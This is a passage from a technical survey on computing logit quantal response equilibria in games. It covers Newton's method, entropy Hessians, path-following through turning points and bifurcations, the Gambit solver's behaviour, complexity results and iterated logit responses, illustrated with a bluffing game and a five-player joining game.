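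A little noise can matter a great deal when the follower is indifferent. The classical solution assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, whereas a logit attacker chooses equally attractive targets with equal probability. Rahman and colleagues find that the classical assumption overstates the value of the classical commitment by about half a point in one game and about 17 points in another. Their quantal commitments beat the classical ones in all 144 tests in which the defender misjudged the attacker, though every attacker was simulated.

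Planning for a noisy opponent is risky if the opponent turns out to be good. Milec and colleagues measured this in a version of the card game Goofspiel with almost 100 million histories, which is too large for their direct search for the best commitment. They compared an approximate Nash strategy, a quantal Nash strategy, and a compromise trained against an opponent who is sometimes noisy and sometimes perfect. Gains and losses are relative to the value of the game:

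| Strategy | Gain against a noisy opponent | Loss against a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Compromise | 2.41 | 3.85 |

The compromise does better than the quantal Nash strategy against both perfect and noisy opponents. Compared with the Nash strategy, it gains roughly twice as much against a noisy opponent but loses far more to a perfect one, so it is the better choice only if the opponent is noisy more than about three-quarters of the time.

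## Newton's method for two-player zero-sum games

The nested-logit saddle point rarely has a closed-form solution. In 2018 Ling and colleagues used Newton's method to solve the case in which every temperature is 1. The method replaces the equilibrium equations with their linear approximation at the current guess, solves the linear equations exactly and repeats. In 2019 Ling and colleagues extended it to separate temperatures.

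### One equation per action

At a saddle point, no small change in x that respects the flow constraints raises the objective, and no such change in y lowers it. We turn this condition into equations by giving each flow constraint a Lagrange multiplier and setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each unknown sequence probability to zero. The empty sequence always has probability 1, so its probability is a constant.

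For an action a at player 1's information set h, the probability x(a) appears in the entropy at h and in the entropy at every information set h′ directly after a. The derivative of the two parts together is

−τ_h[1 + log(x(a)/x(h))] + Σ τ_h′ · (Σ_b x(b))/x(a),

where b runs over the actions at h′. The flow constraints make the last fraction equal to 1. The remaining constants, −τ_h and +Σ τ_h′, follow the same pattern as the multipliers, which enter with a minus sign at h and a plus sign at each h′. Adding τ_h to the multiplier at h therefore absorbs them, and the condition becomes

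(Ay)(a) + Σ V(h′) − V(h) − τ_h log(x(a)/x(h)) = 0.

Here (Ay)(a) is the term g(h, a) from the plan QRE recursion. The adjusted multiplier V(h) is the soft continuation value, since rearranging the equation gives the logit rule at h. For player 2, who minimises, the condition for an action b at k is

(Aᵀx)(b) + Σ W(k′) − W(k) + τ_k log(y(b)/y(k)) = 0,

where W is player 2's soft value, measured in player 1's payoffs. Together with Ex = e and Fy = f, this gives as many equations as unknowns. Any solution with positive probabilities is a saddle point, and the saddle point is unique.

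### The linear system

Let r_x and r_y be the left-hand sides of the two sets of conditions at the current guess. Differentiating everything once more gives the Newton step:

| Equations | Δx | Δy | ΔV | ΔW | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's actions | −Ψ | A | −Eᵀ | 0 | −r_x |
| Player 2's actions | Aᵀ | Φ | 0 | −Fᵀ | −r_y |
| Player 1's flow | −E | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ex − e |
| Player 2's flow | 0 | −F | 0 | 0 | Fy − f |

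Ψ and Φ are the entropy Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives of each player's negative dilated entropy. Ψ has only two kinds of nonzero entry:

- For an action a at h with itself, the entry is (τ_h + Σ τ_h′)/x(a), where the sum runs over the information sets directly after a.
- For an action at h with the player's own preceding action, the entry is −τ_h/x(h).

Φ has the same form in y. The whole matrix is symmetric.

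It is worth rederiving the signs before implementing the method from the original papers. Both papers give the multipliers one sign in the conditions and the opposite sign in the matrix. This does not affect the strategies, but it moves the multipliers in the wrong direction. The 2019 paper also swaps E with its transpose. When it reuses the matrix for derivatives, it reverses the signs of the entropy blocks, and this reversal changes the answer.

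The system always has a unique solution. Suppose some combination of changes (z, w, V, W) made every row zero. Multiplying player 1's rows by z and player 2's rows by w, then subtracting, gives zᵀΨz + wᵀΦw = 0, because the flow rows remove the multipliers and the payoff terms zᵀAw cancel. If both Hessians are positive definite, z and w must be zero, and then so must V and W. The payoff terms cancel because the game is zero-sum. With other payoffs the matrix can become singular, which is one reason solvers for general games use Newton's method as a corrector along a path.

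### Why the entropy Hessian is positive definite

Take any vector z with one entry per action. Write z(h) for its entry at the player's own action preceding h, or 0 if there is none. Then

zᵀΨz = Σ_h τ_h Σ_a (1/x(a)) · [z(a) − (x(a)/x(h)) z(h)]².

This follows from expanding the square. The terms in z(a)² and z(a)z(h) match the entries listed above. Because the x(a) at h sum to x(h), the terms in z(h)² add up to τ_h z(h)²/x(h), which is h's contribution to the diagonal entry of the preceding action.

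The sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only if z(a) = (x(a)/x(h)) z(h) for every action a. At the player's first information sets z(h) is 0, so z(a) is 0 for every action there, and the same equation then makes z 0 at every later information set. Ψ is therefore positive definite for any positive temperatures. Hou and colleagues use the same sum of squares for equal temperatures.

Ling and colleagues argue differently in 2019. They state that Ψ is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and deduce that it is positive definite. The conclusion is right, but the premise can fail. Suppose a player chooses Stop or Continue with equal probability, and after Continue chooses among three actions with equal probability, with both temperatures equal to 1. The matrix is:

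| | Stop | Continue | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Action 1 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the row for Continue, the diagonal entry is 4 and the others add up to 6, so the row is not diagonally dominant. This holds at equal temperatures whatever the probabilities are. The eigenvalues are still all positive: 1.39, 2, 6, 6 and 8.61. Multiplying each row and column by the corresponding x(a) makes every row at least weakly dominant and the rows for the player's first actions strictly dominant, which is enough to repair the argument.

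Other work measures how far the Hessian is from being singular. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (2024) proves that when all temperatures are 1, zᵀΨz is at least the square of a norm of z adapted to the tree, whatever the current strategy. For the special weights in *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games*, zᵀΨz is at least Σ z(a)²/x(a). Numerical trouble therefore comes from entries that become very large as probabilities shrink, not from vanishing curvature.

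The sum of squares also gives the inverse explicitly. For each action a, let w_a be the vector that lists the player's own probability of playing each later action once a has been played, with 1 at a itself and 0 outside the subtree. Then

Ψ⁻¹ = Σ_a (x(a)/τ_h) w_a w_aᵀ, with h the information set of a.

*Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (2021) writes the inverse Ψ⁻¹ as a sum of outer products, each of a vector with itself. Multiplying by Ψ⁻¹ takes one pass up the tree and one pass down. The product EΨ⁻¹Eᵀ is diagonal, with entries x(h)/τ_h. If the opponent's strategy were fixed, a Newton step would therefore take time proportional to the number of actions.

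### Two steps on the bluffing game

The bluffing game has nine unknowns: four sequence probabilities for player 1, two for player 2, and three soft values. The flow constraints reduce the system to three equations for p_H, p_L and q.

Set every temperature to 1 and start from uniform play. All the logarithms cancel there, and each entropy term contributes 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. The reach-weighted advantages are 5/4 for betting High, 1/4 for betting Low and 1/2 for calling. The step solves

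4Δp_H − ½Δq = 5/4

4Δp_L + (3/2)Δq = 1/4

4Δq + ½Δp_H − (3/2)Δp_L = 1/2.

The coupling terms have opposite signs in the two players' equations, which gives the cancellation used above. The solution is Δp_H = 12/37, Δp_L = 1/37 and Δq = 7/74.

At the new point the entropy coefficients are 6.91, 4.01 and 4.15. The condition for High is off by −0.249 because the first step overshot, while the other two are off by less than 0.005. Solving again changes p_H by −0.036, p_L by −0.001 and q by 0.003. The table includes a third step:

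| Newton steps | High bets | Low bets | Player 2 calls | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50000 | 0.50000 | 0.50000 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.82432 | 0.52703 | 0.59459 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.78852 | 0.52595 | 0.59741 | 0.0029 |
| 3 | 0.78566 | 0.52584 | 0.59771 | 0.000014 |
| Equilibrium | 0.78564 | 0.52584 | 0.59771 | |

Near the solution, each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits about doubles with every step. The payoff terms are linear in the unknowns, so the Newton step handles them exactly and only the logarithms cause errors. Replacing log(x + Δ) with log x + Δ/x gives an error of about Δ²/(2x²), so halving the distance to the solution cuts the next error to about a quarter.

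Ling and colleagues' 2019 results show this speed. They stopped Newton's method once the residual, the size of the left-hand sides, fell below 10⁻³. When they then computed the duality gap, which measures how much the players could still gain by deviating, it was already close to the limit of numerical precision on some games.

### Keeping the probabilities positive

The same formula, Δ²/(2x²), shows that the method fails when a step is large relative to the probability it changes. At precision 10, a full first step from uniform play would set High's betting probability to 3.60 and Low's to 1.20. The folding probabilities would then be negative and their logarithms undefined. The update rule in Ling and colleagues' 2018 paper takes the full step. They call the method convergent, but it needs a safeguard at low temperatures.

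The usual safeguard is damping, which takes only part of the Newton step. One rule limits the step to at most 99% of the distance to the point where a probability first reaches zero, then halves it until the residual falls. In this example the rule allows 16% of the full step, which gives betting probabilities of 0.995 and 0.611. If the starting strategies satisfy the flow constraints, they continue to do so after any fraction of the step.

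Damping also makes the method converge from any such start. A small enough step in the Newton direction always reduces the residual. The residual grows without limit as any choice probability approaches zero, so iterates that keep reducing it stay away from the boundary. The matrix is invertible in the region where they remain, and they can converge only to the equilibrium.

Damping can be slow, however. At precision 100, High folds with probability about 10⁻⁵⁸, so a rule that cuts a probability by at most a factor of 100 per step needs about 29 steps to reach that value from one half. Using log-odds as the unknowns removes this problem, because any real number then corresponds to a valid probability. At precision 10, one full step in log-odds sets High's betting probability to 0.999996, close to its equilibrium value. But it sets Low's to 0.94, when the equilibrium value is 0.389, so the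 residual check is still necessary.

Hou and colleagues use another substitution. They write each probability as exp(1 − 1/v), which turns its logarithm into 1 − 1/v, and then express v and a multiple of 1/v as functions of a single unrestricted number. They also use the flow constraints to rewrite the entropy. With separate temperatures, their formula for the negative dilated entropy becomes

Σ_a (τ_h − Σ τ_h′) x(a) log x(a).

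Its Hessian is diagonal, but some entries can be zero or negative. In the example above, the entry for Continue is exactly 0. Both versions give the same Newton step in exact arithmetic when they start from strategies that satisfy the flow constraints. However, Hou and colleagues found that in practice their solvers for the two versions differed in speed and failure rate.

### What one step costs

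The system has one unknown for every action and one for every information set, counting both players. Solving N equations with a dense matrix takes about 2N³/3 multiplications and additions, and storing the matrix takes 8N² bytes.

In 2018, Ling and colleagues solved a four-card poker game with 16 actions and 8 information sets per player, so N was 48. Their largest security game, in which an attacker strikes twice at targets guarded by hidden defenders, had a 10-by-6 payoff matrix. Solving a game of this size once is trivial, but learning from data requires solving it again whenever the estimated payoffs change. In the poker experiments, they went through the data 2,500 times, and they note that one solution could be used for a whole batch of observations because the deck was the same throughout.

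With n cards, N is 12n. A dense matrix for a 1,000-card deck would take 1.15 gigabytes, and doubling the deck would multiply the memory by four and the arithmetic by eight. Sparse storage gives limited help because each player's card can meet almost any card of the opponent's, so about 5n² of the 16n² payoff entries are nonzero.

Because the entropy Hessian has an explicit inverse, one can eliminate the soft values and one player's strategy, keeping only the other player's free probabilities. For the 1,000-card deck, this leaves 2,000 equations instead of 12,000. The smaller matrix is usually dense because it combines A with its transpose. An iterative linear solver can avoid storing a factorisation by using passes over the tree and multiplications by A, but it needs more iterations as temperatures fall.

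Ling and colleagues reached the memory limit in 2019 with random games of several rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously choose from a fixed number of actions, and their choices determine the next round. They report computing the equilibrium for games of one and two rounds, and solving the related linear system for derivatives for games of up to three. With three rounds and 17 actions, the payoff matrix has more than 1.4 million rows and columns, and the sparse solver needed over 10 gigabytes of memory.

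The payoffs take up well under a gigabyte of this memory, because only about 24 million entries are nonzero. Most of the rest must go to fill-in, the new nonzero entries that appear when a solver eliminates variables. The amount of fill-in depends heavily on the order of elimination. Players in these games see each other's choice after every round, so the last round splits into 83,521 separate subgames, each with 34 actions and 2 soft values. Eliminating these subgames one at a time produces 36-by-36 blocks, which need about 1 gigabyte in total. The 10-gigabyte figure therefore comes partly from using a general-purpose solver. The saving would be much smaller in poker, because hidden cards link each information set to many of the opponent's.

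### Second-order solvers since 2024

Most recent second-order methods for games compute Nash equilibria, where no entropy term keeps the probabilities positive. Interior-point methods keep them positive by adding a logarithmic barrier, which they gradually remove. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) applies barriers to realization plans. Its equations fix the product of a probability and its multiplier at a positive number, so one unrestricted variable can determine both. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) uses barriers to find equilibria that are robust to small mistakes.

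*A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the Nash conditions, without barrier functions, as equations that involve projecting a point onto the set of valid strategies. The projection is not smooth, so the paper uses a semi-smooth Newton method, which uses a generalised derivative where the ordinary one does not exist. The method adds a multiple of the identity, proportional to the residual, to the Newton matrix. This term stabilises early steps and shrinks towards zero near the solution.

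One approach starts with a first-order method and switches to Newton's method once the duality gap is small. On random games with 400 rows and 800 columns, one version took 4.29 seconds on average to reach a gap of 10⁻⁸ and only 0.03 seconds more to reach 10⁻¹². There was less to gain from switching on a small poker game and on security games, where the first-order method alone soon became very accurate. The experiments cover only payoff tables. The kinks that complicate this approach do not arise at positive temperatures.

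Faster linear algebra may help more directly. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (Montoison, Shin and Pacaud, 2025) surveys solvers that factorise sparse optimality systems on graphics processors. It reports speedups that often exceed tenfold over comparable CPU code on large problems at medium precision. These solvers avoid pivoting, the reordering of equations during elimination for numerical stability, because it runs poorly on GPUs. Adding small constants of the right sign to the zero diagonal blocks of the Newton matrix above makes it suitable for these solvers, since elimination then works in any order. Fill-in would still limit the size of game that can be solved.

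## Following the equilibrium path in games with any number of players

Outside two-player zero-sum games, several equilibria can exist at the same precision, and the Newton matrix can become singular. A solver that starts from an arbitrary guess may therefore find any of the equilibria or none. The standard remedy is to start at zero precision, where uniform play is the only equilibrium, and follow the equilibrium as precision changes.

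### A curve that turns back

Suppose five players decide, without seeing each other's choices, whether to join a project. Joining costs 0.9. If all five join, each receives 16, and otherwise the project pays nothing. A player whose four opponents each join with probability p gains 16p⁴ − 0.9 by joining. In every logit equilibrium of this game all five players join with the same probability, so

log(p/(1 − p)) = λ(16p⁴ − 0.9).

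Plan QRE and agent QRE coincide here because each player moves once and always gets to move. Dividing the left-hand side by the bracket gives the precision at which any particular p is an equilibrium. The table follows the curve from uniform play:

| Probability of joining | Precision λ |
|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.521 | 0.300 |
| 0.562 | 0.358 |
| 0.678 | 0.300 |
| 0.892 | 0.229 |
| 0.986 | 0.300 |
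| 0.999 | 0.459 |

As p increases, the precision rises to 0.358, falls to 0.229 and then rises without limit. The game has three equilibria at any precision between those two values. At 0.3, for example, the players join 52%, 68% or 99% of the time, depending on the equilibrium.

The curve turns because when each player joins a little more often, joining becomes much more valuable to the other four. Beyond the first turning point, this feedback is so strong that a higher joining rate is consistent with noisier choices.

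A solver that raised λ in small steps and re-solved each time would follow the lowest equilibrium until λ = 0.358, where that equilibrium merges with the middle one and both disappear. Just above this λ, the only equilibrium has p near 0.995. Newton's method, starting from p = 0.56, might jump to it or fail.

From a precision of about 0.80 upwards, the game has two more equilibria, which form a separate curve. One end of that curve approaches the Nash equilibrium in which everybody stays out, and the other approaches a Nash equilibrium in which each player joins with probability 0.487.

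### Why the principal branch leads to an equilibrium

In almost all games, the equilibria at all precisions form smooth curves that never cross, fork or stop. The principal branch starts at uniform play, at zero precision, and must continue to ever higher precision, where it approaches a Nash equilibrium. It cannot return to zero precision, because uniform play is the only equilibrium there and the curve has already left it. It also cannot stay within a bounded range of precisions, because it would then have to end or close into a loop.

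The exceptions are usually symmetric games. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Uniform play is then an equilibrium at every precision λ, but at λ = 2 two more curves branch off from it, one towards each way of coordinating. At this crossing, called a bifurcation, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives the solver uses) loses rank, and nothing in the game favours one new curve over the other.

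A tiny change to the payoffs separates the curves and connects the starting point to one of the coordinated outcomes. Hou and colleagues prove that almost any sufficiently small perturbation of their equations gives a smooth path, and they add a random vector with entries below 10⁻¹² in their experiments. The perturbation is harmless numerically, but in a perfectly symmetric game it determines which equilibrium the method selects.

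### Predictor and corrector

Path-following needs a set of equations whose solutions are the points on the curve. Turocy's system for agent QRE, which Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, restate, uses the logarithm of each action probability as an unknown, v(a) = log p(a | h). At each information set it singles out a reference action a₀ and requires

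v(a₀) − v(a) − λ[U(h, a₀) − U(h, a)] = 0 for every other action a

Σ_a exp(v(a)) = 1.

A game with n actions in total gives n equations. Counting λ as an unknown makes n + 1 unknowns, so the solutions form a curve. A predictor-corrector method follows it by repeating four operations:

1. **Tangent.** Compute the Jacobian J, which has n rows and n + 1 columns, and find the direction t of length 1 for which Jt = 0. Two opposite directions qualify, and the solver takes the one that continues forwards.
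2. **Prediction.** Move a distance s along t.
3. **Correction.** The curve bends and the tangent does not, so the predicted point is slightly off. Newton steps bring it back. Each one makes the smallest change that satisfies the linearised equations, and it may change λ as well as the probabilities.
4. **Step length.** Increase s if the Newton steps converged quickly, and reduce it if they converged slowly or failed.

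The distance s is arc length, measured in all n + 1 unknowns together, which lets the method follow the path around a turning point. In the joining game, the path turns at p = 0.562. The λ component of the tangent is zero there and negative just beyond it, so the solver starts to lower λ while p continues to rise. At the turning point, the full Jacobian still has rank n, but the square matrix that remains when λ is fixed is singular, so solving at one precision after another fails.

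The first step in the bluffing game starts at zero precision, where the log-odds of betting High, betting Low and calling grow at rates of 2.5, 0.5 and 1 per unit of λ. These rates are the payoff advantages against uniform play. The log-probabilities of the two actions at each information set change at half that rate, in opposite directions. The squares of these six log-probability rates, plus 1 for λ itself, add up to 4.75, so a unit of λ corresponds to √4.75 ≈ 2.18 units of arc length, and a step of 0.03 raises λ by 0.0138. The predicted probabilities of betting and folding High are then 0.50868 and 0.49147, which add up to 1.00015, and the corrector removes the excess.

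*Computing logit Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Bland, 2023) explains the same algorithm step by step for payoff tables. Its example uses data from an experiment with twelve matching-pennies games. In these games, the path runs from uniform play to the unique Nash equilibrium.

### Why the unknowns are logarithms

Like log-odds, logarithms keep every probability positive. They also make the curve nearly straight at high precision, where an action that earns δ less than the best one has a log-probability of roughly −λδ plus a constant. Because this is linear in λ, the tangent predicts it almost perfectly and the steps can become very long.

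The documentation for Gambit, whose solver follows Turocy's 2005 paper for strategic-form games and his 2010 paper for extensive-form games, shows part of a path for a small game by Selten. λ rises from 0 to 0.0229 over the first step. Together with the changes in the five log-probabilities, this gives an arc length of 0.0300, the default first step. By the end of the printed path, λ has passed one million and is growing by 10% from each point to the next, which matches the default limit on growth in step length. At that rate, the step length grows from 0.03 to 100,000 in about 160 steps.

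Such high precisions are necessary only for finding the limit. By default, Gambit stops when no player could gain more than 10⁻⁸ of the game's payoff range by deviating. The range in the bluffing game is 4, so the largest permitted gain is 4 × 10⁻⁸. In equilibrium player 2 calls twice as often as folding, so at precision λ the expected payoff from calling must be higher by (log 2)/λ, and player 2 loses about 0.23/λ by folding one time in three. Bringing this loss below 4 × 10⁻⁸ takes a precision of several million. If every player's limiting choice were a pure action, the remaining gains would shrink exponentially as precision rose, and a much lower precision would be enough.

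### Using Gambit's solver

For a game tree, Gambit computes agent QRE by default and plan QRE if the user asks for the reduced strategic form. Two researchers who both report "the logit equilibrium from Gambit" may therefore have used different equilibrium concepts. According to the documentation, the same difference arises in games where players have private types, because the solver gives every type the same precision, without the reach weighting of plan QRE.

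The solver measures its steps along the curve, so a user cannot choose in advance the values of the precision λ at which it reports equilibria. Gambit's tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* uses a separate function that traces the branch and then solves accurately at each requested λ. In the tutorial's matching-pennies game, player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.587 at λ = 1, 0.618 at λ = 2, 0.617 at λ = 3 and one half in the Nash limit. Tracing the whole branch takes 193 points.

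A branch that turns back can pass through the same precision more than once. In the joining game, a program that stopped the first time it reached λ = 0.3 would report that players join 52% of the time, and would miss the later equilibria on the same branch where they join 68% and 99% of the time. Anyone who needs an equilibrium at a particular precision should trace the branch well beyond it and check whether λ falls. The same caution applies to estimation. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) discusses the estimation methods in detail.

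A bug report described the tracer stalling at a bifurcation and wrongly returning that point as a Nash equilibrium. In *Fix #492*, the contributor AndresFerCervell proposed a code change that resolved seven failures among 196 test games. Turocy replied that a new way of perturbing the path would change the solver's output on games with a bifurcation. According to the changelog in Gambit's *Install*, version 17.0.0-beta.2 refines the perturbation method and reports every bifurcation the solver finds. The result for a symmetric game can therefore depend on the version of Gambit used.

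### Accuracy where play never goes

Cao and Dang give two small games on which Gambit 16.2.1 did not reach the accuracy they wanted. Each game has a unique sequential equilibrium:

| Probability | Exact | Gambit 16.2.1 | Cao and Dang |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, player 1 | 0.285714 | 0.284830 | 0.285710 |
| First game, player 2 | 0.125000 | 0.125367 | 0.125000 |
| Second game, player 1 | 0.666667 | 0.666252 | 0.666654 |
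| Second game, player 2 | 0.666667 | 0.667079 | 0.666660 |

The errors are below 0.001, and all four probabilities belong to information sets that equilibrium play never reaches, so the errors don't affect what happens in equilibrium. But they matter to someone computing a sequential equilibrium, which has to specify sensible behaviour at every information set.

Cao and Dang point out that some log-probabilities go to minus infinity, so the path is unbounded. That alone does not explain errors of this size, and rounding may be part of the cause. If the move leading to an information set lowers the player's payoff by δ, its probability is about exp(−λδ), which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero once λδ exceeds about 745. Computing payoffs conditional on reaching that set then requires dividing zero by zero. The error in a mixed choice shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ. In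 the bluffing game, an error of 0.0004 in the calling rate corresponds to λ of about 600, which is near the point where this rounding would begin if δ is around 1. Stopping early would produce similar errors, because deviating at a decision that is almost never reached adds almost nothing to a player's overall gain.

Their own method avoids the problem by adding a small probability to every action and shrinking it as the path proceeds. It also replaces the logarithm with a bounded variable and continues to a precision of about 100,000. The combination is more accurate on these two games, but the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

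### The cost of the Jacobian

In a two-player game in sequence form, the payoff part of the Newton matrix is the same at every step. With three players, the effect of player 2's action on player 1's payoff depends on what player 3 does, so the solver has to recompute the payoff entries at every point. In agent QRE, dividing by the probability of reaching an information set makes the payoffs there depend on the choices above it in the tree as well as those below. The resulting Jacobian has many nonzero entries, which makes it slow to factorise.

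Hou and colleagues trace the path in realization plans to reduce the number of unknowns. Their tests use the modified logit equilibrium described earlier, in which players evaluate plans against slightly perturbed opponents. Standard plan QRE is the special case with no perturbation and a uniform starting point. They generated 20 three-player games of each size, with random payoffs between −10 and 10, and compared two sequence-form versions with the original method for the reduced normal form.

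In the smallest games, with two actions at each information set and a depth of five moves, the median time was about 8 seconds for both sequence-form versions and 340 seconds for the normal form. The normal form had slightly fewer variables in these games, but it was slower because each step took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.04 for the sequence form. The normal-form method failed on all 20 games in each larger three-player configuration and in each of the eight four-player configurations.

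The sequence-form methods also performed worse as the trees grew. The times below are medians for the version that uses dilated entropy directly. The last column gives the failure rate of the version that rewrites the entropy with the flow constraints.

| Depth | Iterations | Seconds | Seconds per iteration | Failures | Failures, rewritten entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 | 8 | 0.04 | 5% | 5% |
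| 6 | 210 | 34 | 0.16 | 5% | 0% |
| 7 | 256 | 227 | 0.9 | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 306 | 1,753 | 5.7 | 45% | 95% |

Going from depth 5 to depth 8 raises the number of iterations by little more than half, but the computation per iteration rises more than a hundredfold. The path does not get much longer in the runs that succeed. The computation at each point limits the method, and most of it goes into forming and factorising the Jacobian.

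A run counted as a failure if it exceeded a limit on time or iterations. No time in the results is above 1,800.1 seconds, which suggests a time limit of half an hour. The median time at depth 8 was 1,753 seconds, so many of the failures there may have been unfinished runs. To succeed, a run also had to bring the path parameter t below 10⁻⁴, whereas a precision of 10 corresponds to t = 0.29 and a precision of one million to t = 0.07. Hou and colleagues needed t to approach zero because they were selecting a normal-form perfect equilibrium. A researcher who wants plan QRE at the precisions seen in laboratory data could stop much earlier, and might see fewer failures.

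Long, narrow trees were easier. In four-player games with two actions and a depth of 50, the direct version took a median of 591 seconds and failed on 25% of games, while the rewritten version took 740 seconds and failed on 20%. The direct version was faster in seven of the eight four-player configurations, and the rewritten version failed less often in six. Both versions describe the same path, so these differences come entirely from how the equations behave numerically. Cao and Dang saw a similar effect with two equivalent systems for sequential equilibrium, where one system took an average of 681 seconds and the other 2,093 on two-player games with 43 and 85 information sets.

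Better code can still save a lot of time. According to its changelog, Gambit 17.0.0-beta.2 computes agent QRE substantially faster and spends about half as long factorising Jacobians during path-following.

### How hard the limit is to find

Faster steps cannot remove the worst case, because following the path far enough finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. At precision λ, no player in a plan QRE can gain more than (log m)/λ by deviating, where m is the player's number of plans. This holds because the logit rule maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times entropy, and entropy is at most log m. An equilibrium at high precision is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium.

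Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game given as a payoff table is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with one known end must have another end, although the path may be exponentially long. A path-following method that always reached the limiting equilibrium in polynomial time would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a multiplayer game with hidden information is at least as hard.

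Reaching the particular equilibrium at the end of a given path appears to be harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. Cao and Dang cite Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani's result that carrying out a widely used path-following method for fixed points is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Cao and Dang state that the result also applies to their own method and to Turocy's, but do not give a separate proof for logit paths. If they are right, using the principal branch to choose among equilibria is harder than finding an arbitrary one.

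These results concern the hardest games, and a modest-sized poker game can be much easier. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested Gambit 16.4 on three-player Kuhn poker. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a four-card deck, then plays a single betting round with at most one bet. The game tree has 601 nodes and 48 information sets. On a laptop, Gambit's logit solver returned a strategy for the full game in 2 minutes 34 seconds, although Ganzfried did not check how close it was to equilibrium.

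On a smaller version of the game, without clearly bad actions, the logit solver took 43 seconds, and no player could gain more than 0.000017 chips by deviating from its answer. Gambit's other methods did not apply, crashed or had not finished after ten minutes. Ganzfried's own method, which expresses the equilibrium conditions as a quadratic program, took 2.47 seconds and was accurate to about 10⁻¹⁷, but it had not solved the full game after 24 hours.

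The two methods also found different equilibria of the smaller game. In the logit solver's equilibrium, player 1 loses 0.028 chips per hand and player 3 wins 0.048. In the other method's equilibrium, player 1 loses 0.021 and player 3 wins 0.042. Both are correct, since the game has infinitely many equilibria, but only the logit solver's was selected by a rule. Ganzfried concludes that logit tracing seems to be the best method with a convergence guarantee for games of moderate size. For very large multiplayer games, he concludes that the only option is iterative self-play, which has no such guarantee.

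## First-order methods for large game trees

Newton's method and path-following both solve a system of linear equations at every step, and in a large tree solving it takes most of the time and memory. A first-order method needs only the current payoff of each action, which it gets by multiplying a strategy by the sparse payoff matrix. For the 1,000-card poker deck, one such multiplication for each player takes about 20 million arithmetic operations in total. Factorising the full Newton matrix in dense form takes 58,000 times as many operations, and factorising the reduced system of 2,000 equations takes 270 times as many.

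### Repeating the logit response

The simplest first-order method computes each player's logit response to the others' current strategies and repeats. If the strategies stop changing, they form an equilibrium by definition.

At low precision λ, the iteration converges because noisy players barely react to changes in payoffs. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) shows that when payoffs change, logit probabilities change by at most λ/2 times as much, measured by Euclidean length. Let K be the largest factor by which a change in the players' probabilities can change their payoffs, ignoring any constant added to all of a player's payoffs. One round of the iteration then multiplies the distance between any two strategy profiles by at most λK/2. If λK is below 2, the game has a single equilibrium and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. Older proofs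 used λ instead of λ/2, so they covered only half this range. Wang's theorem also allows each player a separate precision.

In the bluffing game, K is 0.79 if player 1's decisions with High and Low count as separate choices, so the theorem guarantees convergence below a precision of 2.53. The true limit is slightly higher. Suppose the players respond in turn, as in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (2013). Close to the equilibrium, each round reverses the error in the calling rate and multiplies it by

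(λ²/4) · q(1 − q) · [9p_L(1 − p_L) + p_H(1 − p_H)].

This factor is 0.145 at λ = 1 and reaches 1 at about λ = 2.83. Simultaneous responses have the same limit.

Above the limit, the players' strategies cycle. At precision 10, starting from a calling rate of one half, player 1 bluffs with 92% of Low cards. Player 2 then calls almost every time, player 1 cuts bluffing to 0.7%, player 2 cuts calling to 0.7%, and player 1 goes back to bluffing almost every time. This repeats forever, although the game still has a unique equilibrium, with a bluffing rate of 39% and a calling rate of 70%. Averaging over the cycle does not recover the equilibrium, because both averages are close to 50%.

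In games that are not zero-sum, the iteration can converge and still miss some equilibria. In the five-player joining game at precision 0.3, it converges to 52% from any start below the middle equilibrium of 68%, and to 99% from any start above it. But it finds the agent QRE of a centipede game at any precision, because the last mover's choice settles in the first round, the previous mover's in the second, and so on back to the first move.

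Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, treats the loss of stability as a feature of how people play. Compte raises the precision from zero until the iterated response stops converging, and predicts play at that point. This removes the free parameter, and rescaling all the payoffs does not change the prediction. In the bluffing game, this method would predict that High bets 98% of the time, Low bets 49% of the time and player 2 calls 67% of the time. Compte reports a good match with data from several well-known games, including the centipede game. However, the prediction depends on how players adjust, and Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise the limiting precision.

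### The primal-dual method

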